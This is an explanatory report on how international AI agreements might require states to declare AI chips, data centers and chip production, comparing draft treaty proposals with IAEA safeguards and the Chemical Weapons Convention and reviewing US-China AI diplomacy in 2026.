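# Declaring AI Data Centers, Chips and Chip Production Under an International Agreement

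## What a compute declaration is, and where proposals for one stand

A compute declaration is a formal statement in which a government tells other governments, or an international body, what computing hardware for artificial intelligence it has. Researchers have proposed such declarations as one part of international agreements to limit AI, much as states that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material. As of early December 2026 no agreement requires one. An entry for a single site might look like this (the place, the firms, the second chip and all the numbers are invented):

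| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Marrow Creek, two buildings, with map coordinates |
| Owner | Tessel Property |
| Operator | Orrin Cloud |
| AI chips | 24,000 NVIDIA H100; 6,000 Kestrel-2, each twice as fast as an H100 |
| Total computing speed | 36,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power capacity | 60 megawatts |

Marrow Creek is a data center, meaning a building or group of buildings full of networked computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The entry names both the firm that owns the buildings and the firm that runs the machines, because they are often different. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. A well-known one is the H100, from the American company NVIDIA. Chips differ a good deal in speed, so a bare count is misleading, and analysts convert to H100-equivalents instead. One unit is the speed of one H100, about 990 trillion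 operations per second at 16-bit precision (a number format that uses sixteen binary digits for each number). The 6,000 Kestrels count as 12,000 H100-equivalents.

Power capacity is the most electricity the site can draw at once. It limits how many chips the site can run, though it does not show what they are doing. If each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling (a round figure for illustration), then 60 megawatts can run at most 40,000 chips.

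A state's first declaration is the baseline inventory it submits when an agreement starts to bind it. The state then updates this inventory on a fixed schedule, because operators keep buying, moving and scrapping chips. The verification body, which checks the declarations, could be an international organisation or, in a bilateral deal, the two states checking each other.

### Why hardware

Governments that want to limit AI could regulate research, data, finished models or computers. Most of these are easy to copy or hide. A researcher can memorise a training method and take it to another laboratory, and a finished model is a file. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects, made in a factory and sold to a buyer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification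 on the properties of AI chips: they are expensive and specialised, frontier development takes thousands of them, and a small number of suppliers dominate their production.

Some arithmetic shows why the number of chips matters so much. Their draft agreement prohibits any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary sums that a computer performs) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. The time a run of $C$ operations takes on $N$ H100-equivalents is roughly

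$$t = \frac{C}{N \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times u}$$

where $u$ is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Take $u$ as 40 percent, an assumption. One H100 would then need about 80 years to reach the $10^{24}$ limit. A thousand would need a month. Marrow Creek would get there in under 20 hours.

So a single chip is harmless for this purpose, but a large site can break the rule in less than a day, probably before any inspector could arrive. To prevent this, a verification body would have to know about the site beforehand, which is the basic argument for declaring hardware as well as training runs.

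A chip inventory loses some of its value each year, a weakness that Scher and colleagues largely concede. Better algorithms quickly increase the capability that a given amount of computation yields, so smaller collections of hardware become enough to matter. Scher and colleagues also expect hardware to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks to loosen the longer an agreement takes. They propose pairing the limits on computation with a ban on research that would erode those limits. The ban would have to be policed through interviews and whistleblowers. It looks much harder to verify than a count of chips, and a hardware declaration contributes little to verifying it.

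### Correct and complete

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of practice in checking declarations. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons places all its nuclear material under IAEA verification. The state reports what it has and where, keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each facility, and lets inspectors compare those accounts with what they find. The state keeps the material for civilian use, and the other parties get some assurance that none of it has gone into weapons.

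Inspectors in such a system have two different things to establish. Correctness is whether what the state declared is accurate. Completeness is whether the state declared everything it was obliged to declare. For the invented entry above:

- Marrow Creek holds 27,600 H100s and the state declared 24,000: the declaration is incorrect.
- The figure of 24,000 is right, but the state left out a second data center altogether: the declaration is incomplete.

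An inspector who can enter the building and count the chips can settle the first case. The second is harder because nobody has told the inspector where to look. For this reason, the IAEA treats its "broader conclusion", which also covers undeclared material, as a separate and more demanding finding. Small errors of the first kind still matter. The 3,600 missing H100s are 15 percent of the declared H100s, a gap that a careless stocktake might produce, but on the same assumptions as before, they could complete a prohibited training run in about eight days.

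### Who proposes declarations, and for what

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They want to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think may take decades. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance. Existing AI applications could keep running.

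Under this plan, the coalition must first locate the AI chips that already exist, then track new ones as factories produce them, then monitor what the chips do. Declarations help with the first task. The draft combines this mandatory reporting with supply-chain tracking, intelligence work, power-consumption monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (inspections at short notice of a suspected site). It relies on so many sources because the parties would trust one another little. Nobody designing this expects a state's own account to suffice, but that account can be checked against the other sources.

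The authors accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. The whole design depends on the premise, which many governments reject, that a halt is the only acceptable response to the risk of extinction.

One can want declarations without that premise. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, leave the choice of rules open. A treaty might require safety tests before a model's release, or limit military uses, or share benefits, and they argue that much of the verification problem stays the same: somebody has to identify which models, data and code the chips were running. They break the task into four parts:

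1. Verify that models and their outputs came about in the way the developer claims.
2. Verify that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
3. Verify that the use of known AI data centers is fully accounted for.
4. Verify that nobody has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for violations.

They use "declared" in a slightly different sense, applying it to *uses* of computing hardware, self-reported and preferably through technology that protects confidential information, whereas the Marrow Creek entry declares the hardware itself. The first kind of declaration depends on the second, because a verifier can only say that a data center's use is accounted for if it knows how much computing the data center can do, and that figure comes from the chip inventory. The fourth part is the completeness problem again, which no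 inventory of known sites can solve.

For these tasks, Baker and colleagues draw on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of checking: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judge that the layers that depend on people could be ready soonest, and that states could probably evade the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review. Ben Harack and colleagues published another study of verification in July 2025, which also does not settle which rules states would verify.

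The proposals cover different amounts of hardware. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips over multiple months. The draft treaty sets lower limits, which makes much smaller collections of chips relevant. A thousand H100s could cross its prohibited line in a month, so its threshold for the clusters that states must declare is also low. A rule that covered only frontier models would need a much shorter list of sites than a rule meant to stop everyone from approaching the frontier.

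Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept all of this at once. In an appendix, they describe a gradual, staged path from present conditions to the full agreement. For declarations, this could start with limited data that states volunteer, go on to confidential annual disclosures between governments, and end with binding registers of chips and sites. The early steps would be easy and would give officials practice in compiling and comparing figures. A verification body could check whether volunteered figures are correct, but it could judge whether they are complete only once a binding obligation specifies what states must declare.

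### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which any such agreement would need, are talking about AI, but so far not about declaring compute. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At a summit in Washington the same week, the leaders formally named it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both.

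A declaration is a standing inventory that a state owes whether or not anything has gone wrong, while an incident channel carries news after something has. The channel agreed by the United States and China could in principle carry inventories too, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the two governments left open which incidents would justify using it and what information each would pass to the other. VOA (2026) reported that the channel was not yet operational in mid-November.

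Before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). That is the closest an American official has come to the idea of a compute declaration. But days later Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

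Those hoping for something more specific looked to the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. That agenda did not include chips.

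The main result on AI from the hour-long meeting was an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use the technology. It became public when Bessent described it on television; no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump had warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Back in Washington, he changed his tone and said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

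None of these reports mentions an exchange of data on chips or data centers. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. Nobody has defined the "joint guardrails", so they could in theory come to include hardware data. That seems unlikely soon, because Washington is trying to keep its best chips from China and Trump says that he does not want to open up.

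The United States has meanwhile been organising its partners, and in November it and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains. It is a declaration in the diplomatic sense, a joint statement of intent. The signatories say they will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but VOA's account of the text mentions no duty to tell one another what chips they hold.

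Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rich countries to agree on common AI standards in a "pact" by the leaders' summit in Manchester a year later. Few people know what form it would take, according to Politico reporting relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, and the pact would need American and Chinese approval.

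## Choosing what to declare and the size above which it counts

Any compute agreement would need to specify what each entry in a declaration contains and how small a collection of chips must be for a state to leave it out. Longer entries give inspectors more to check but also force firms to reveal more. The size limit determines whether officials in a large country have to look through a few hundred sites or several thousand.

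### What each field is for

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require each state to submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and to update it at least every 90 days. The register would have to give the location, type and quantity of the AI chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the interconnects, meaning the links that join the chips. It would not have to give the clusters' power capacity, owners, operators or tenants.

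Declaring a site's location helps inspectors and satellite analysts find it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. But a complete list of sites could also guide an attacker.

The type and number of chips together give the total computing speed, which firms keep secret. In *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry, Pilz and Heim (2023) note that the performance of installed hardware hardly ever becomes public.

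Declaring serial numbers stops a state from showing inspectors the same chips twice. Suppose 5,000 of the H100s declared at Marrow Creek are really running at a secret site. The operator could truck in 5,000 from another declared site before an inspection, and the count would match the declaration. With serial numbers, the inspectors would notice that those chips were declared at the other site. Operators probably have the numbers on file already, so declaring them is mostly clerical work.

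Interconnects matter because chips can share a large training run only if they can exchange data quickly. A hall of 24,000 H100s joined by fast links can train a large model, while the same chips in separate servers may be useful only for answering users' queries. A chip count does not distinguish the two. Declaring the links, however, would reveal the network design, which some firms will consider more sensitive than the number of chips.

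Power capacity is the easiest field to declare, since the utility already knows it, and inspectors can partly check it from outside the fence. Marrow Creek has the power for 40,000 chips and declares 30,000. An inspector would want to know about the room for 10,000 more. The gap may be innocent, since Pilz and Heim warn that a stated capacity can include reserves in case the main supply fails. Still, power is so easy to include that leaving it out of the register looks like a mistake.

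If declarations name each site's owner and operator, a checker can add up what one firm holds across many sites. A list of tenants would show who uses the machines, but customers expect confidentiality, and cloud tenants can change by the hour, so a quarterly list would already be out of date when it was submitted. A narrower duty to declare only tenants who reserve, say, a tenth of a site for a month or more would cover a big training run and leave most customers off the list.

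The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical arms, limits what rivals learn from declarations. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a factory that handles more than a set amount of certain sensitive chemicals reports its address, its owner or operating company, its main activities, its production capacity and the amounts it made, used and traded. Other member states can request a list of these sites with their names, addresses and activities, but the capacity and amounts stay with the inspectorate. An AI agreement run by an international body could treat chip counts the same way. In a bilateral deal, the rival is the inspectorate, so the chip counts could not be kept from it.

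### Who declares rented chips

A company can run its hardware in its own building or in one that a specialist firm operates, which is called colocation. In either case, it can use the hardware itself or rent it out online as a cloud provider. Pilz and Heim describe all four combinations. The most complicated is a cloud provider in a colocation building, as at Marrow Creek, where Tessel Property owns the buildings, Orrin Cloud owns and runs the machines, and a customer (call it Fennick Labs) rents some of them.

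Tessel knows the power supply, Orrin knows the chips and how they are linked, and Fennick knows what it is computing. As Pilz and Heim point out, a cloud customer usually does not know where the hardware is, so Fennick could not declare Marrow Creek.

The state files the declaration, but it needs one firm to be responsible for each chip. The hardware owner is the natural choice because it has the purchase records and can open the racks. Tessel could confirm the power figure separately, and Orrin could name Fennick as a tenant.

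It is less obvious which state should file. Suppose Orrin is an American company and the Marrow Creek site is in Norway. Under the draft, each party must make sure that clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities. A party could read that phrase as covering its territory or its companies. Norway and the United States might therefore both declare the site, making the world total too high, or each might leave it to the other. The primary duty to declare should fall on the state where the chips are, because only its officials can let inspectors in.

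### Speed, power or a count of chips

A size threshold needs a unit. The simplest is the number of chips, which an auditor can count from invoices, but this measure gives owners a reason to buy faster ones. An owner who replaced 16 H100s with 16 hypothetical Kestrel-2s would double the computing speed without changing the count.

Scher and colleagues measure speed instead, through a score called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

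$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip performs per second, in trillions. Each multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16-bit precision, which count as 990 trillion operations. Multiplying 990 by the bit length gives $990 \times 16 = 15{,}840$.

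Including the bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about the same for both, and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one format over the other. TPP does not include memory, which also affects how well a chip trains models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but judge that speed matters more.

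Power is an attractive measure because outsiders can estimate it. Pilz and Heim call it one of the most useful proxies for a site's computing capacity, mainly because nothing better is available, but they caution that each generation of hardware does more with the same energy. A threshold in megawatts would therefore exempt more computing capacity every year. If the threshold were 10 megawatts, a site just below it could hold about 6,700 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Filled with Kestrel-2s, and assuming they draw the same power, the site would hold the equivalent of 13,300 H100s. It would still be exempt, but it could complete a prohibited run of $10^{24}$ operations in about two days instead of about four (at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed).

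Lowering the power threshold does not help much. Sixteen H100s need about 24 kilowatts, and even a computer room drawing 100 kilowatts looks like any of the millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers in the United States, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements. Computing speed is therefore the better unit for the threshold, with power declared as well so that inspectors can use it to check the chip count.

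### Sixteen H100s

The draft's unit of declaration is the "covered chip cluster", which it defines as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a total speed greater than 16 H100-equivalents. Two servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16, so they are not covered, but adding a third in the same building makes all 24 chips a covered cluster. A single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack, which has 72 chips, is also a covered cluster.

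Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit their limits on training. They assume 8-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, and 50 percent utilisation. Sixteen of them then manage

$$16 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16}$$

operations per second. They reach $10^{22}$, where monitoring of training runs begins, in about 7.3 days, and $10^{24}$, the prohibited level, in about two years. So the owner of a cluster just below the line could fairly easily do a run that ought to have had approval, but would find a prohibited run slow going. Cost was another consideration. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists would not cross the line by accident. The number is admittedly a guess, and they expect that it might have to come down to eight. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty,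 with Annotations*, a parallel version of the text published alongside the 2025 book of that name, mentions that 16 is twice what the book calls clearly safe.

Other proposals start much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the thresholds of several, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025. Those two set limits in operations per second. Here they are converted at the H100's 16-bit speed:

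| Operations per second | H100-equivalents | What applies above this speed |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ | 16 | Declaration and monitoring (draft agreement) |
| $10^{17}$ | about 100 | Licence (*A Narrow Path*) |
| $10^{18}$ | about 1,000 | Licence (*Keep the Future Human*) |
| $10^{19}$ | about 10,000 | Prohibition (*A Narrow Path*) |
| $10^{20}$ | about 100,000 | Prohibition (*Keep the Future Human*) |

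Marrow Creek, at 36,000 H100-equivalents, would be illegal under *A Narrow Path* and would need a licence under *Keep the Future Human*.

The lowest threshold is meant to make a prohibited training run take too long on unmonitored hardware. The draft agreement is the strictest of the three in absolute terms, but the loosest by this measure. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, a cluster just below the licensing threshold would need about 320 years to complete a prohibited run under *A Narrow Path* and about 32 years under *Keep the Future Human*, but only two years under the draft. This is because the other two prohibit training only above $10^{27}$ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than the draft's, while their cluster thresholds are only about 6 and 63 times higher, respectively. To get the same margin as *Keep the Future Human*, the draft would have to cover anything faster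 than about one H100.

Baker and colleagues, by contrast, confine their discussion to thousands of chips. They suggest that a practical limit might be in the hundreds of thousands, because frontier developers were already near that scale in early 2025. They argue that a much lower limit would intrude on consumer hardware.

### How many sites that means

In July 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (both 70 percent confidence intervals). They thought they had probably missed many smaller company-owned sites and many sites in China. The estimates also predate most of the recent construction for AI.

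Very roughly, 10 megawatts can power 10,000 H100s and 0.1 megawatts can power 100. So a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would give a verification body at most a workload like that of the IAEA, which monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty by Scher and colleagues' count. A threshold of 100 could mean more than ten times as many sites. About a third of all data centers were in the United States, so American officials alone would have had 3,000 to 10,000 to consider.

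Most of those buildings hold no large AI cluster and would never be declared, but someone has to check each one before ruling it out. The draft's own threshold is lower still, at around 0.024 megawatts, so the places to check also include server rooms in universities and offices that aren't in any count of data centers.

Scher and colleagues would shorten the list of sites by moving hardware. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to ship their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. If there were still too many sites to monitor, the verification body could demand further consolidation. This would keep the register manageable, but these owners would have to give up physical possession of their computers instead of only reporting them.

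### Tiers, as for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets different thresholds for different chemicals. It sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three schedules, roughly by their commercial use and their relevance to chemical warfare, according to UK government (2016) guidance on inspections. Schedule 1 holds the chemicals closest to weapons, and under the US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* every declared Schedule 1 facility is open to routine inspection, whatever its output. Schedule 2 chemicals must be declared from 1 kilogram for the incapacitating agent BZ, 100 kilograms for some others and 1 tonne for the rest. The Schedule 3 threshold is 30 tonnes, according to India's national authority for the convention, NACWC. Plants that make ordinary organic chemicals must declare once the whole site's output reaches 200 tonnes, because the same equipment could make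 more dangerous chemicals.

For Schedule 2 chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections start at ten times the declaration threshold. The inspectorate therefore knows about many more sites than it has to visit, and it already has a record of a declared factory that later grows large enough to be inspected.

This last feature would be easy to copy. States could declare clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and inspectors could routinely visit those above 160. But on Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 160 H100s would reach the prohibited level in about ten weeks. For clusters between the two thresholds, the verification body would rely on the owner's word, backed by the chance of a challenge inspection. Someone who thinks one illegal run could be catastrophic will not accept that, and the draft subjects every covered cluster to monitoring. The gap would be harmless in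 an agreement about the largest models, which take thousands of chips to train.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules are a weaker model because they rest on differences between substances. A factory can accumulate any amount of an industrial solvent without ending up with a nerve agent, but ten clusters of 16 chips become a cluster of 160 once someone connects them. Tiers by type of hardware would be a better parallel, with a low threshold for fast, well-connected accelerators and a high one for old chips and gaming cards. The convention treats diluted chemicals in a similar way. It generally exempts weak mixtures unless the total quantity and the ease of recovering the chemical pose a risk. Likewise, a warehouse of gaming consoles contains a lot of computing power, but it would be tedious to extract.

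Scher and colleagues also consider phasing in the duty by size. States could declare and centralise sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, with smaller sites following later. This would let intelligence services build up their search effort. They concede that it would also give states more time to hide chips and set up secret sites. Smaller clusters are the easiest to hide, and states would have the most time to hide them.

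### Holdings just under the line

Any threshold gives owners a reason to stay just below it. The draft counts chips together if they are in one place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total (faster than internet connections outside data centers), or if they are networked to share work. States must not split up a cluster to escape the definition, and owners of smaller holdings must not move their chips between sites to evade monitoring.

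A firm could buy 160 H100s after the agreement starts and keep them unconnected, with 16 in each of ten offices. It would not have broken up an existing cluster, and its chips would fail all three tests for a networked one. The definition also covers "any set" of AI chips, but the draft does not specify whether chips in ten separate places with one owner count as a set. If they do not, there might be no sign of a covered cluster until the firm connects them.

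Baker and colleagues treat chips as part of the same cluster if a single entity controls them, however many locations they are in. This test would catch the ten offices, which is another reason to list owners in the register. On its own, it would miss ten shell companies with 16 chips each in the same building, which the draft's location test catches. An agreement could count chips together if they meet either test.

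The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers owners who drop below the threshold when a declaration is due. They must declare a Schedule 2 plant if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or if they expect it to in the next year. A compute agreement could use nearly the same wording.

### A line that has to fall

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that thresholds must come down as algorithms improve, and the decline could be fast. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year (an illustrative rate), 16 H100s could do as much after three years as 128 can today, and a threshold of 16 would have to fall to two to cover the same capability. Consumer hardware is also improving. Baker and colleagues avoid defining "large-scale" by today's leading chips because industrial hardware may become consumer hardware within some years. If that happened while the threshold was falling, an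 agreement written for data centers would end up covering gamers' home computers.

The draft's emergency procedure lets the head of the technical body change the cluster threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. In the parallel public version, a 15-member council decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus, so no single country could block a lower threshold.

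States have 120 days to compile their first registers and then send updates only every 90 days. A thirty-day emergency cut in the threshold from 16 to 8 could therefore lapse before most of the newly covered owners appeared in any register. Governments could avoid this by having firms report domestically at a lower threshold than the agreement sets, so that the data already exist when the agreement's threshold is cut.

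## Widening the declaration: what the IAEA Additional Protocol asks for

The register in Scher and colleagues' draft covers AI chips and the links between them, but not the factories that build servers, the substations that feed a data center or a company's plans for its next campus. Similarly, the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements mainly cover nuclear material and the places that hold it. In 1997, six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's board approved a model for a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts this protocol also describes the activities around the material, in what a 2002 IAEA booklet calls an "expanded declaration".

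These activities matter because much of the work can be done before any controlled item is present. Engineers can bring a uranium enrichment centrifuge to an advanced stage of development without using any uranium, so an inspector who only checked uranium accounts would miss that work. Similarly, a firm can build a data center, including its power lines and cooling, before the first chip arrives.

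### Article 2, item by item

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) lists what a state must report. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) includes sample declarations for an imaginary country, Ruritania.

The list begins with research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium ore to waste. A state must describe any such research that uses no nuclear material, and say where it takes place, if the state funds, authorises or controls the research or has someone do it on the state's behalf. This covers research in seven areas, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing (recovering plutonium and uranium from used fuel), but not basic science. To decide whether research is covered, the IAEA suggests asking whether it would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application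 would help to develop one of the seven areas. Measuring reaction rates for a new reprocessing method therefore counts, but similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope does not, because its application wouldn't help to develop any of the seven areas.

For each nuclear site, a state also supplies a map and describes every building's size and use, and its contents if the use does not make them obvious. The purpose is to detect secret work that uses the staff, equipment and services of a declared site. Ruritania's declaration lists 26 entries for its research centre, including a cafeteria, a visitor centre and four security gates. A state must include substations and cooling towers on the site, whoever owns them. The state draws the site boundary itself, which is a weakness, so the IAEA recommends an explanation wherever the boundary seems to have been drawn to exclude a building. Ruritania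 leaves out three former uranium laboratories and notes that it has sold them to private companies.

A state must also report the scale of 15 kinds of manufacturing and construction, including making centrifuge parts, heavy water and very pure graphite. According to VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), this list targets chokepoints in the fuel cycle. The IAEA derived it from a "physical model" of every nuclear activity that a state could use to turn raw material into weapons-usable material. The duty covers only actual production, so a state does not have to report a factory that could make centrifuge tubes but has never done so.

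For uranium mines and the plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore, the state gives locations, operating status and estimated capacity. It reports actual output as a national total, and breaks this down by mine only if the IAEA asks. It also reports unrefined material at each location that holds more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. If smaller holdings of more than a tonne each exceed the same limits in total, the state reports them as a single national figure.

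States must also report some nuclear material that is outside the IAEA's usual checks. The IAEA can exempt small amounts, or material for non-nuclear products, but the state must still report the amounts and uses. For non-nuclear products, this duty ends once the material is in its final form. The state must also report the location and any further processing of waste that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even after the IAEA has stopped applying safeguards to it.

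A state also describes its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the responsible authorities have approved them. Ruritania first declares a plan for a power station with three reactors, and in its next update cuts the number to two. Finally, Article 2 covers any operating data that the state and the IAEA agree on, and exports of listed equipment.

### Private research

Most of these duties apply whoever does the work, so a state must report a private graphite factory or uranium mine just as it would its own. But it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report research in which it has no part, and only if that research concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain highly radioactive waste. It does not have to report private research on reactor design. The same "reasonable effort" standard applies when the IAEA asks about activities outside a site that it thinks may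 be connected with the site's work.

The stricter duty can also apply to private research. The Congressional Research Service (2017), summarising Article 2, describes the duty as covering "government-controlled" research, but the IAEA reads it more broadly and counts government ownership, funding, administrative control or licensing as state involvement. On that reading, a government that licenses a private laboratory's enrichment project must report on it in full.

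The United States collects information on research both with and without government involvement, and its *Report Handbook for Locations* contains a separate form for each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008) also states that the Protocol extends to privately funded work.

### Deadlines

Under Article 3, the first declaration is due within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force. Updates are due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year. If nothing has changed, the state has to say so. Export reports, however, are due quarterly, and a state must give 180 days' notice before it further processes the waste described above.

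A change made on 1 January can therefore go unreported for more than 16 months. That delay is tolerable for a uranium mine, but not for a site like Marrow Creek, which could break a training limit within a day. Scher and colleagues' 90-day updates suit chips much better, though annual reports could still work for slow-changing things such as a site's buildings.

### The same list for AI

Each item on the Protocol's list has a rough counterpart in AI. In the table, "extrapolation" marks a counterpart inferred from the Protocol's text. The table names Scher and colleagues where they have proposed something similar.

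| Protocol item | AI counterpart | Origin | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on a nuclear site | Data-center buildings, substations and cooling plants, with a map | Extrapolation | Chips can run far from any declared site, wherever there is enough power |
| Listed manufacturing | Assembly of AI servers, fast networking equipment and cooling systems | Extrapolation | Ordinary cloud services use much of the same equipment |
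| Uranium mines | Chip factories and their capacity | Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory; reporting capacity is an extrapolation | Most states have nothing to report |
| Small and exempted holdings | A national total for AI chips in clusters below the threshold | Extrapolation | Owners may not know that they count |
| Waste no longer under safeguards | Retired AI chips, with notice before anyone refurbishes them | Extrapolation | A retired chip may work as soon as someone plugs it in |
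| Ten-year plans | Planned campuses and their power supply | Extrapolation | Firms can change their plans much faster than reactor builders |
| Research without nuclear material | Research that uses large training runs | Scher and colleagues would require approval for some training runs; a wider research report is an extrapolation | Private firms do most of it and guard the details |

The national total for small holdings may be the most useful of these. A firm that spreads 160 unconnected H100s over ten offices might not appear in a register of covered clusters, but its chips would count towards the national total, and continued growth in that total would at least prompt questions.

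The protocol's item on research is the hardest to apply to AI. It covers work that engineers do before they need the controlled material, whereas a report on large training runs would cover work that already uses the controlled chips. Research on better algorithms is a closer parallel, since much of it needs few chips. But Scher and colleagues would ban much of that research, and a state that secretly continued it would be unlikely to declare it.

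Three differences between the industries weaken the whole list. One is that AI hardware has so many civilian uses. Very pure graphite has civilian uses too, and Ruritania's declared producer sells nearly all of its output for non-nuclear purposes. But the Protocol's list is short and its specifications are narrow, so manufacturing that doesn't fit a state's nuclear programme stands out. A country that makes hundreds of centrifuges but has no enrichment plant would have to explain what they are for, while a country with a surplus of fast network switches could say they are for its banks, film studios and phone companies. Narrow specifications, such as listing only switches above a certain speed, would help, but many legitimate buyers would remain.

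Private ownership is another difference. If an AI agreement copied the Protocol's wording, much of the research at the leading companies would fall under the softer duty, or under none. Under the IAEA's broad reading of state involvement, however, a government that licenses large training runs has authorised them and can be required to report on them in full. Otherwise, negotiators would have to extend the firm duty to private research explicitly.

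Power companies build reactors to run for decades, but AI companies replace their chips after a few years, so most of a ten-year plan for computing would be guesswork. A three-year plan would be more realistic, perhaps with a longer one for power supply. The lists of equipment would also go out of date quickly. The IAEA model handles this sensibly by letting the board amend the lists on the advice of an expert group. The changes take effect four months later without a new round of ratification.

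### Statements that have to agree

Wide declarations help checkers because they describe the same activities in several ways. Richard Hooper, who managed the programme that led to the Protocol, explained the method in an article for the IAEA (2003). Evaluators check whether the present programme fits the planned one, whether production, imports and stocks of material fit the use the programme implies, whether imported equipment has a plausible purpose, and whether research matches the declared plans. They also compare the declarations with inspection findings, satellite images and published sources.

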